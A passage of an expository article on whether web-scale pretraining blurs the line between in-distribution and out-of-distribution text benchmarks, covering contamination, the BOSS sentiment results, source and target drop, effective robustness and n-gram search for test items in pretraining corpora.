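# Whether web-scale pretraining turns out-of-distribution text benchmarks into in-distribution ones

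## What "out-of-distribution" means for a model pretrained on the web

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to do well on data from a different source than its training data. Researchers measure it with test sets, which are examples with known answers that they keep out of training. A test set is in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training data, and OOD if they come from a different one. When researchers chose all of a model's training data themselves, they could easily tell which kind of test set they had. This is hard for language models trained on a large part of the public web. These models often score well on test sets designed to be OOD, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model can handle unfamiliar text or was trained on similar text.

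During pretraining, a model learns to predict words from their context in a very large body of unlabelled text, mostly from the web. RoBERTa, a widely used model from 2019, was pretrained on more than 160 gigabytes of text, including encyclopedia and news articles, literary works and web pages. A developer then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task, often by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts an instruction, sometimes with a few labelled examples, into its input. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the usual approach in language research since 2018.

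The example throughout is a sentiment classifier that labels short texts "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Its developer fine-tunes it on Amazon product reviews and tests it on tweets. The pairing comes from BOSS, a set of OOD tests that Yuan, Chen and colleagues built for *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) because they found earlier tests too easy. Going from the reviews to the tweets is a distribution shift by any ordinary standard. The reviews cover 29 product categories and are about 72 words long in the training set, while the tweets are about 19. Yuan and colleagues also measured how similar the datasets were by turning each text into a vector, averaging the vectors in each dataset and taking the cosine between the averages, scaled so that identical datasets score 100. Amazon reviews scored 86 against a second collection of product reviews and 25 against the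 tweets. A model fine-tuned on the reviews lost about forty points of accuracy on the tweets.

### Three distributions

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the ordinary standard formally. A distribution shift occurs when the training distribution P_tr(X, Y) differs from the test distribution P_te(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), the two can differ in the texts, in the rule that links a text to its label, or in both. If only the texts change, the shift is called a covariate shift. For example, tweets are shorter than reviews and full of hashtags, but "love it" is praise in both. The rule can also change, as with "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review (*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, 2022).

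This definition has room for one training distribution, and a pretrained classifier has two. Three distributions therefore need names:

- P_pre, the distribution of the pretraining text;
- P_task, the distribution of the task training data, here labelled Amazon reviews;
- P_test, the distribution of the test data, here labelled tweets.

The classic definition compares P_test with P_task, so the tweets are OOD whatever the model processed before fine-tuning. But if P_pre contains a great many tweets, the classifier has already been trained extensively on the way people write on Twitter, and the relevant comparison for its score is between P_test and the other two distributions together. Yu and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy may reflect the distance between the test data and the pretraining and training data combined, rather than the distance between test and training data. The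 absence of a drop may likewise reflect how close the test data is to the combined data.

Definitions of distribution shift still don't separate pretraining from fine-tuning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, defines a shift as p_train ≠ p_test. Its example is a model trained before 2023 that places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami, so "train" there has to mean pretraining. In the Amazon example, p_train would normally refer to the fine-tuning data. The term is ambiguous, so a claim that a test is OOD is incomplete unless it specifies which data the test is being compared with.

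### Why membership is a matter of degree

Suppose, then, that the reference set includes P_pre. It is tempting to ask whether tweets are in it or not, but for a web-sized corpus this is nearly always the wrong question. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, represents the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of sources,

P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P_j is one source and α_j its share of the whole. Theory has a clean result for text that lies wholly outside such a mixture. If some set of inputs has probability zero in training and a positive probability at test time, one can construct two tasks that agree on all the training data and give opposite labels on that set. No learner can tell from its training data which of the two it faces, so none can guarantee a low error on both.

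The result is correct but rarely applies, because almost any readable English has some probability under a mixture this broad. A strict yes-or-no test would classify nearly everything as in-distribution, so it would not be informative. The useful measure is how much similar text the corpus contains, and even a tiny share can be a lot of text. If tweets make up one millionth of a corpus of ten trillion tokens (the word pieces that models process), the corpus still contains ten million tokens of tweets. At thirty tokens each, that is more than 300,000 tweets, about fifty times the number of labelled tweets in the training part of the BOSS tweet dataset.

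Two reasonable measures of how far a domain lies from the pretraining data can disagree. Gururangan and colleagues, who define a domain as a distribution over language that characterizes a topic or genre, tried to measure how far four domains lay from RoBERTa's pretraining text. News and Amazon reviews shared much of its vocabulary, while biomedical and computer science papers shared much less. But when RoBERTa had to predict hidden words, reviews looked the furthest away, with a loss of 2.10, against 1.63 on computer science, 1.32 on biomedicine and 1.08 on news. This is probably partly because reviews are hard for any model to predict, since further pretraining on nearly 25 million of them only lowered the loss to 1.93. Domains also overlap. Reviews and news shared 40% of their most frequent words, and some news articles about films or phones read much like reviews.

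The obstacle is practical as well as conceptual. Zhao observes that a broad training mixture makes many target domains less unusual, but that outsiders usually cannot inspect the mixture and so cannot say which domains it covers.

### Routes of exposure

Suppose a test contains the tweet "Third time this week the 38 bus never showed. Brilliant." with the label "negative". The pretraining corpus might contain related text in any of the following forms.

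1. The item with its label. Someone has posted the dataset file on the web, and the crawl that gathered the corpus picked it up.
2. The item without its label. The crawl took in the tweet from Twitter or from a page that quotes it.
3. A reworded item, such as "The 38 failed to turn up again, that makes three this week. Just great."
4. Other text of the domain: millions of tweets about buses, football and breakfast, none of them in the test.
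5. Other examples of the task, for instance film reviews with "positive" or "negative" written beside them.

Test material in training data is usually called contamination. Items 1 and 2 are verbatim contamination, and training on item 3 is soft contamination. Item 4 is domain exposure, and item 5 is task exposure.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) instead distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies, items with the same meaning, and "domain-level" contamination, which is data from approximately the same distribution as the test, such as another random part of the same benchmark. For the tweets, that last level would include other tweets with sentiment labels, so it would combine domain exposure with task exposure. These are better kept separate, because a corpus can contain tweets without sentiment labels, or sentiment labels for other kinds of text.

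Copied test items are the easiest kind of contamination to look for, but other pretraining text can also improve a model's results on a test. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, an early model that is small by present standards, on several kinds of contaminated data and then measured summarization and question answering. Text from the test's domain often helped as much as the test data itself. Finding no test items in the pretraining data therefore does not establish that a test is out-of-distribution.

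*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 55-study review that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, and infers that contamination can rarely be ruled out. That inference seems right. But the work also makes the stronger claim that good benchmark results are the product of training data that contain much of the test material. This does not follow, because being unable to rule out contamination does not show that it caused the results.

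### What unlabelled text can and cannot teach

Domain exposure is the hardest route to assess because unlabelled tweets are only samples from P(X), while a classifier needs P(Y | X). No number of unlabelled tweets can determine P(Y | X), since the correct label depends on the task. The same sentence may count as negative when the task is sentiment and as positive when the task is to detect toxic language, so something other than the tweets has to supply the mapping from text to label.

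In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). One of its 4,096 internal units turned out to track sentiment. A threshold on this single unit classified film reviews from IMDb with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for all the units together. The model had learned to distinguish praise from complaint without labels, but labelled examples were still needed to find the unit and set the threshold. Not many were required. On another set of film reviews, a few dozen or fewer were enough to match some earlier systems, and a few hundred beat all of them. Pretraining on product reviews helped less with Yelp reviews of businesses, where accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended slightly below that of a simple classifier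 based on word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is because hospitality, location and atmosphere matter on Yelp but hardly figure in product reviews.

In some cases even the labelled examples are unnecessary. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) note that one can classify a movie review by appending "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. They call a task natural if a linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves it with small error. They prove that if a language model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, its features solve such tasks with an error of order √ε.

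The theorem's guarantee applies to an average over the pretraining text, so it is weaker for rarer domains. If tweets make up a share α of that text, the model's excess loss on tweets can be as large as ε/α while the average stays within ε.

Unlabelled text teaches no mapping except to the extent that people write the answer down, which they often do. Reviewers close with a verdict, tweets end in ":(", and Amazon prints a star rating next to each review, which is effectively a label.

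Further pretraining on unlabelled text from the domain helps some tasks much more than others when labelled data is available. Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same labelled data with and without this extra pretraining. For classifying the sentiment of IMDb reviews, with 20,000 labelled examples, pretraining on Amazon reviews raised the score from 95.0 to 95.4. For classifying why one computer science paper cites another, with 1,688 examples, pretraining on computer science papers raised it from 63.0 to 75.4. Pretraining on news articles instead raised it only to 66.4, so most of the gain came from the domain of the text and not from the additional training.

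### Who raised the problem

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that a growing share involve what it calls assumed shift, where the experimenters say that test and training data differ but neither check this nor cite anyone who has. Most of these experiments tested a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. According to the review, the shift goes unchecked because pretraining corpora are large and many are not public.

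Yuan and colleagues had this difficulty with their own benchmark. They had carefully selected tweets that were OOD relative to the Amazon reviews, but after testing large language models on them, they conceded that it is "still ambiguous" which datasets are OOD for such models. The only shift they regarded as confirmed was temporal, meaning data released after the model's training cutoff. Even a tweet written after the cutoff may not be OOD, because it may closely resemble many older ones.

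In 2024, Yu and colleagues asked how to define distribution shift for a model that already contains so much from pretraining, and called this a fundamental open problem. They discuss two ways to avoid it. One is to discard the pretrained weights and train every model from scratch, which is clean but expensive. The other is to collect new test data, such as the photographs taken specifically for the image benchmark ObjectNet, though this works only until a web crawler collects the new data too.

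Many researchers still use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two benchmarks are OOD for the models it tests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that OOD data is less clearly defined for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because nobody has a good model of the natural distribution of language.

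In *At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues say that true OOD datasets are hard to define for massively pretrained models. They therefore began by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, so that any typo would be OOD by construction. They then tested the effect of typos on ordinary models. With errors in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. That is a real weakness, but it does not by itself show that the input was OOD, because the web is full of typos.

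### Two readings of a high score

Suppose a pretrained classifier does well on the tweets after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews alone. One explanation is that the robustness is real, because pretraining gave the model an ability to recognize sentiment even in kinds of text it has hardly encountered. Another is that tweets were plentiful in P_pre, perhaps with the test items among them, so the test was OOD only relative to P_task.

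The score is consistent with both readings, but they predict different results if one pretrains the model again without tweets. If the robustness is real, the new model should do about as well as the original, or at least lose no more accuracy than a model pretrained with the same amount of text removed at random. If there was no real shift, accuracy should fall towards that of a model with no useful experience of tweets. A result in between gives an estimate of how much of the score each reading explains.

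It matters whether one removes only the test items from the training data or their whole domain, as a parallel from images shows. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions on the web, does unusually well on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from its training data and found that it still generalized well, which suggested that its robustness was real. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the cleaned data and found that at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the cleaning. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did markedly worse on renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalization. "Illusion" is perhaps too strong, since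 their experiments also show that training on either natural images or renditions brings some generalization to the other.

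## The robustness gains of pretrained models and how they are measured

The measured robustness gain from pretraining depends on the tests, the models compared and the metric. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, an early comparison for text, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on seven datasets. To produce a distribution shift, they either split one dataset by its metadata or paired two similar datasets from different sources. For example, a model might learn sentiment from reviews of American restaurants and be tested on reviews of Japanese ones. It might also learn from SST-2, a set of short comments by film critics, and be tested on IMDb, which contains longer reviews by ordinary viewers.

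The older models included a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, and LSTMs, neural networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The LSTMs started from ready-made word vectors such as GloVe. The newer models were BERT, RoBERTa and close relatives, which are transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) pretrained on unlabelled text.

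In rating how close two sentences are in meaning, an LSTM lost more than 35% of its score on sentences from a new source, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. Pretrained models' scores also changed little on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After training on pairs from telephone conversations, BERT scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

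Larger versions of BERT did not narrow the gap between old and new domains. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that one of the biggest differences between the two is the amount of pretraining data. Pretraining also helped classifiers detect text unlike their training data. A classifier trained on the film reviews in SST-2 should be less confident about a newsgroup post on motorcycles than about another film review. When the confidence threshold was set to catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, models without pretraining also flagged nearly every film review. Pretrained models always did better than chance, but they were far from reliable.

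Hendrycks and colleagues rejected higher accuracy as the explanation for pretrained models' robustness, since it does not by itself narrow the gap. They thought large and diverse pretraining data was only part of the explanation. Models built on GloVe were less robust than BERT, even though GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion.

This comparison rules out the idea that robustness simply grows with the amount of text. It is weaker evidence against the idea that robustness comes from exposure to text like the test data, because GloVe stores a single vector for each word and so cannot retain how people phrase a complaint, however many complaints its corpus contains. BERT's pretraining data is better evidence that exposure isn't the whole explanation. BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and books, which include few restaurant reviews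 or telephone transcripts, yet its accuracy changed little from one cuisine or conversational genre to the next.

### Choosing harder shifts

Those were small steps, though, and Yuan and colleagues built BOSS to replace tests of this kind. They list many earlier papers that used SST and IMDb together, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues and GLUE-X, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented as the first attempt at a unified benchmark for OOD robustness in language. SST and IMDb both consist of film reviews, and their similarity was 84.62 on a scale where identical datasets score 100. A model that goes from SST to IMDb has to cope with longer texts by less practised writers, but the subject stays the same.

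The code repository for BOSS, *ood nlp*, lists three principles for choosing datasets. A model trained on the source dataset must learn enough to handle the task, the datasets for one task must come from diverse distributions, and the shifts must be challenging. Yuan and colleagues picked a large and varied source dataset, removed candidate datasets that shared its text source or closely resembled it, and then trained a model on the source to find which remaining candidates caused the largest drops in performance.

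For toxic language detection, for example, Yuan and colleagues used Civil Comments as the source, with 60,000 training comments that cover six subtypes of toxicity. They excluded two candidates that resembled it too closely, with similarity scores of 76 and 80. Two others consisted of tweets, so only one could stay, and they kept the one with more implicit hate speech because it was harder. They also dropped a set of posts from a white supremacist forum because T5-large, a pretrained model of moderate size, still scored 80% on it after training on Civil Comments.

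The similarity rule had exceptions. BOSS includes AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments with typos and distracting sentences added to mislead models, despite its similarity of 95 to its source. It also includes a question-answering set with a similarity of 96, which people wrote to defeat models trained on the source. "OOD" in BOSS therefore covers deliberately difficult text as well as unfamiliar domains. This also applies to sentiment, where one of the three shifted sets is DynaSent, whose creators used adversarial methods to collect sentences that existing models would misclassify.

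Choosing tests by the size of the drop also creates a selection effect. For entailment and question answering, Yuan and colleagues picked the tests using the same scores that serve as the fine-tuned baseline in their comparison with large language models. That baseline was therefore already known to fail on these tests. A model with different weaknesses will tend to look better beside it, even if it is no more robust overall.

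### The sentiment scores

The following accuracies, in percent, come from the June 2023 preprint. The other two shifted sets are SST and SemEval, which consists of tweets. There are three labels, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.63 | 51.11 | 50.93 | 74.13 |
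| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 75.66 | 54.05 | 37.60 | 46.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 85.63 | 74.46 | 68.33 | 77.04 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did worse than T5-large on Amazon reviews but better on the other sentiment datasets. In the abstract of the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference that December, Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better on familiar data and prompted large models on shifted data. This is true for sentiment, but across all five tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo without examples beat the small fine-tuned models on only eight of the fifteen shifted tests, and it lost on all three name-recognition tests.

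Exposure to web text cannot by itself explain the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and T5 on sentiment, because T5 was also pretrained on web text. LLaMA-7B was also pretrained on a great deal of web text, yet it scored barely above guessing on tweets. Unlike T5, GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to follow instructions and was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

T5's corpus came from an April 2019 web crawl, before DynaSent existed, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data run into 2021 and could in principle include DynaSent items. However, a model would have to memorize about half the test for memorization alone to raise a score from 47% to 74%.

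T5's failure may come partly from a difference in what "neutral" means for reviews and for tweets. Yuan and colleagues kept only Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, so a neutral review is one with three stars, which typically mixes praise and complaint. A neutral tweet more often expresses no opinion. Fine-tuning would then have taught T5 a labelling rule that is wrong for tweets. Such a change in P(Y | X) would hurt even a model that interprets tweets perfectly.

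The SST results fit this suspicion. SST's sentiment scores run from 0 to 1, and Yuan and colleagues built its neutral class from the middle fifth of that scale, much as they had done with the stars. GPT-3.5 Turbo leads T5-large by only 1.88 points on SST, compared with 27.08 on DynaSent and 18.43 on SemEval. This is not proof, since SST also consists of reviews, and its similarity to product reviews could explain the smaller gap.

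Better fine-tuning did not close the gap either. Yuan and colleagues tried five existing robustness methods, and the best raised T5's accuracy on DynaSent by about half a point. Combining several models raised the score on SemEval by five points but cut accuracy on Amazon from 91% to 51%.

### Source drop and target drop

The usual way to turn such scores into a measure of robustness is to subtract the accuracy on the new domain from the accuracy on the old one. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that this is only half of what one needs to know. They write SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST for a model trained on the source and tested on the target, and TT for a model trained and tested on the target. Then

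source drop = SS − ST,

target drop = TT − ST.

The source drop equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference, SS − TT, which is positive when the target domain is harder than the source even for a model trained on the target domain.

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the target drop there is 5. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so the target drop there is −5. Since the model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C, it would be odd to call its result there a failure of robustness.

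The source drop can also err in the other direction, making a model look more robust than it is. BERT scores 82.3% on letters and 81.4% on telephone conversations, so its source drop is slightly negative and it looks perfectly robust. But if BERT scored 86% after training on letters, its target drop would still be nearly four points.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. For sentiment, they used reviews of airlines and of five categories of Amazon products. A fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 95.8 within a domain and 92.8 across domains, but the worst cases were a source drop of 13.9 and a target drop of 19.8. They also found that larger fine-tuned models lost less performance on classification tasks, contrary to what Hendrycks and colleagues had reported.

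Calderon and colleagues mainly warn that a large source drop often reflects a harder target domain. In every task, accuracy after a shift followed the target's in-domain accuracy more closely than the source's. For prompted models, the difference between source and target in-domain accuracy accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drop, depending on the task. For fine-tuned models, it accounted for at least 75% in five of the seven tasks, but only 34% for sentiment. So when a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on reviews loses accuracy in a new domain, much of the drop may well be a real failure to transfer. Calderon and colleagues still count BOSS among the benchmarks of particularly hard examples, and think such benchmarks make the problem look worse than it usually is.

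The source domain is harder to define for prompted models. In this study they received four labelled examples in the prompt, and a shift meant that the examples came from a different domain than the test item. On sentiment, GPT-4 averaged 95.2 with examples from the test item's domain and 94.7 with examples from another, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. Word-frequency differences between source and target on sentiment correlated strongly with the fine-tuned models' target drops (0.73) but hardly at all with the prompted models' drops (0.12). One would expect this if four examples do little to fit a model to their domain.

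A model can also have a small drop but poor accuracy. On aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task of identifying the opinion expressed about each feature of a product or service, the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 when the domain changed, while GPT-4 fell only from 51.0 to 47.9. GPT-4 started with a much lower score, and the two models' final scores were nearly equal.

In Calderon and colleagues' study, more fine-tuning data usually raised both in-domain and cross-domain scores, but it could also widen the gap between them. They attribute this to the model becoming more strongly anchored in the source domain. A related pattern had appeared in image classification and question answering, where pretrained models trained on less in-distribution data sometimes did better out of distribution. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) test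 how far that pattern extends.

Applied to BOSS, the formula gives T5-large a source drop on DynaSent of 90.94 − 47.38 = 43.56 points. The same subtraction for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 85.63 − 74.46 = 11.17, but this measures only how much harder DynaSent is for the model than Amazon. Amazon is not its source domain, since nobody fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews or put any in its prompt. Its 85.63 is its accuracy on another test, and either score could equally be subtracted from the other. The two drops therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo is about four times as robust as T5-large.

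T0-3B, a version of T5 trained on many tasks written as instructions, is an extreme example from the same benchmark. With no examples in its prompt, it scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil. Its "source drop" would be −70 points, which would suggest that deliberate attacks improved its performance. Most likely it labeled nearly every comment toxic, and toxic comments are rare in Civil Comments but common in AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored nearly the reverse, 89.70 and 20.17, as one would expect from a model that labeled nearly everything harmless.

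Calderon and colleagues' source drop can be calculated properly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Yuan and colleagues also ran the model with labelled examples in the prompt. With Amazon examples it scored 87.75 on Amazon and 77.18 on DynaSent, a source drop of 10.57. With DynaSent examples it scored 79.10 on DynaSent, so the target drop is 1.92. The remaining 8.65 points are the difference between the two in-domain scores. On the tweets the source drop is 22.49 and the target drop is 1.53. By this measure, examples from the wrong dataset hardly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it did poorly on the tweets even with tweets as examples.

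That target drop does not show how well GPT-3.5 Turbo would perform in an unfamiliar domain. A few tweets in the prompt are a poor substitute for training on tweets, and changing the examples does not change the model's pretraining. Both drops compare one kind of task data with another (P_task in the earlier notation) and do not account for P_pre.

### Effective robustness and its reference set

Another objection to measuring robustness by drops is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. A new model's five-point gain on tweets may be no more than one would expect from its gain on reviews. Effective robustness is meant to remove this effect. Taori and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2020. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation.

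One takes a set of baseline models and records each one's accuracy on a reference test and on a shifted test. After the transformation logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lie close to a straight line. The fitted baseline is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where x is accuracy on the reference test, w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of logit. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the baseline predicts:

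ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ref(f)).

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.7. A model that scores 80% on the reference test should then score 66.5% on the shifted one, and a model that scores 90% should score 81.7%. If the first model actually scores 75% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 8.5 points.

The calculation works well when all the models have the same training data and the reference test comes from the same source. Shi and colleagues tested it on models with different training data: 36 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set with new photographs.

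When ImageNet was the reference test, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models' line and so appeared more robust. Switching the reference test to a sample of YFCC reversed this, putting the ImageNet models mostly above the YFCC models' line, even though neither group's accuracy on the shifted test had changed. A model does relatively badly on a reference test that does not match its training data. This lowers the baseline's prediction for its accuracy on the shifted test, so the model exceeds the prediction more easily.

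Comparing T5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo can lead to the same mistake. Amazon reviews are in-distribution for a T5 fine-tuned on them, but they are only one of many domains for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Amazon as the reference, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lower reference score and the higher score on tweets, which makes it look effectively robust. If the reference were a labelled sample of everything in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, T5 might well look more robust.

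Shi and colleagues' correction is to use a reference test for each training distribution. With two, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in various proportions. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the prediction.

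Most of the apparent gains then disappeared. The average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION, a web collection of captioned images, fell from 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference to zero with both references. For YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The baseline's fit improved most on renditions such as paintings and cartoons, where it explained 22% of the variation in accuracy with one reference and 98% with two. A likely reason is that web collections contain renditions, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, so accuracy on a reference test sampled from LAION reflects a model's training on them.

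Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so that improvement alone is weak evidence for the two-reference baseline. The baseline also generally predicted the accuracy of other models better, which is stronger evidence. Some of these other models kept part of their gain. On renditions, ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION had an effective robustness of 39.8 points with one reference and 7.5 with two.

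A model with effective robustness near zero can still perform well on shifted data. A CLIP model can be far more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet classifier and have no effective robustness, as long as its accuracy on data like its training data predicts its accuracy on sketches. This distinction matters little to users who only want sketches classified, but it helps explain CLIP's accuracy, because it suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from the training data and that the training method added little.

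For language models, the correction is so far mostly theoretical. Shi and colleagues tested it only on images and list language as future work. The method requires full knowledge of every model's training distribution, which excludes models with private training data. It also assumes that the reference distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted test. Applying it to text would require a labelled sentiment test sampled from the pretraining mixture, with forums, news comments and tweets in their actual proportions. If the tweets in that sample resembled those in the shifted test, a good fit would be hard to interpret because the shifted test would no longer be out of distribution.

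A single straight line is also less dependable for text. When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of their fine-tuned models, the sentiment results formed two lines: a flat one, mainly for small models with poor accuracy on Amazon, and a steeper one starting at about 85% accuracy. A baseline fitted to the weak models would underestimate the strong models' accuracy on the shifted tests, making them appear to have effective robustness they may not have. For entailment, the relation was V-shaped, and accuracy on the shifted tests fell and then rose as source accuracy improved. On AdvCivil, accuracy only fell as source accuracy improved.

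### Scores since 2025

Newer models do well on shifted sentiment tests, but most of the recent scores use different labels from BOSS and are not directly comparable with its results. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026) tested two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The models chose only between positive and negative, which removes the difficult neutral class. Their accuracy was between 92.1% and 94.7% on the Amazon reviews, and between 81.0% and 89.8% on film comments from SST-2 and on tweets.

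The study then trained classifiers on the film comments or the tweets to correct Qwen's answers, using the strength of emotion-related signals inside the model. This raised accuracy on Amazon by 0.5 to 1.8 points without any further training on Amazon data. Labelled data from another domain made little difference to a model that was already good at the task. The higher scores on Amazon also support the suspicion that product reviews are an easy domain. If so, every shift away from them starts with a positive in-domain difference.

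*The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) reports a harder test with three labels, using posts from two online patient communities. Prompted language models agreed with the majority label on 81% to 89% of posts. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 83% to 86% when its prompt included examples from experts. For BioBERT-SemEval, a small biomedical model trained on labelled tweets, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 across the labels and the two communities. As in BOSS two years earlier, the small model was tied to its task training data, while the large ones needed no such data.

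The labels for these tests have changed less than models' scores on them. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS and DynaSent as OOD benchmarks for large language models, with Amazon reviews as the in-distribution dataset, even though it defines OOD relative to a model's training data in general. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* uses product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, because such reviews are "likely underrepresented" in training data. That may be true of Flipkart reviews, but product reviews in general are among the most common kinds of opinionated text on the web.

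*EnDive* (2025), the most informative recent comparison, keeps the tasks from existing tests but puts them into five varieties of English, including African American, Jamaican and Singaporean English. On SST-2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strong models at the time but since superseded, stayed within about two points of their accuracy in standard English when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step, the gap grew to as much as 6.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Claude answered about 89% correctly in standard English and between 41% and 83% in the other varieties.

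Robustness to a dialect depends on the task as well as the model, since the same model kept nearly all its accuracy on one task and, in the worst case, lost more than half of it on another. Deciding whether a comment is favourable may need only a few recognizable words, while solving a word problem requires every quantity and relation, some of which the rewriting may have damaged. Familiarity with the original SST-2 items, which have been on the web for years, may also explain the steady sentiment scores, although GSM8K was public too and Claude's score on it still fell.

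## Finding test items in pretraining data

If a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for items from a test such as SST-2. Many developers keep their data private, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test, which is much less reliable than searching the data.

### Searching an open corpus

Many later audits follow a procedure that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They ignored capital letters, punctuation and spacing so that trivial differences would not hide a match. They then cut each test item into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and searched for these in the training corpus. They counted an item as "dirty" if any of its n-grams appeared in the corpus.

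Suppose the tweet about the bus has one more sentence: "Third time this week the 38 bus never showed. Brilliant. Guess I'm walking to work again." Normalized, it has 16 words and therefore four 13-grams, starting at each of its first four words. If a web page in the corpus quotes the tweet exactly, all four match. If the page has "came" instead of "showed", none of them match, because all four include that ninth word. The search counts the tweet as clean, even though the corpus contains 15 of its 16 words in the right order.

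A search for 8-grams would catch the altered copy, because the eight words before the change are intact. But shorter n-grams match more often by chance. Brown and colleagues chose n according to the length of the shorter items in each test, with a minimum of eight words for ordinary text and a maximum of 13 to save computation. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) also concludes that a reasonable n depends on the length of the test items. Short items such as tweets and one-line film comments are therefore awkward to search for. Without its last sentence, the tweet about the bus has only ten words, so it contains no 13-gram.

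Instead of flagging an item for any match, one can require that most of it matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text and searched it for items from 24 tests. They took the 50-character stretches of each item that start at a new word and calculated

η = (number of stretches found in the corpus) / (number of stretches in the item).

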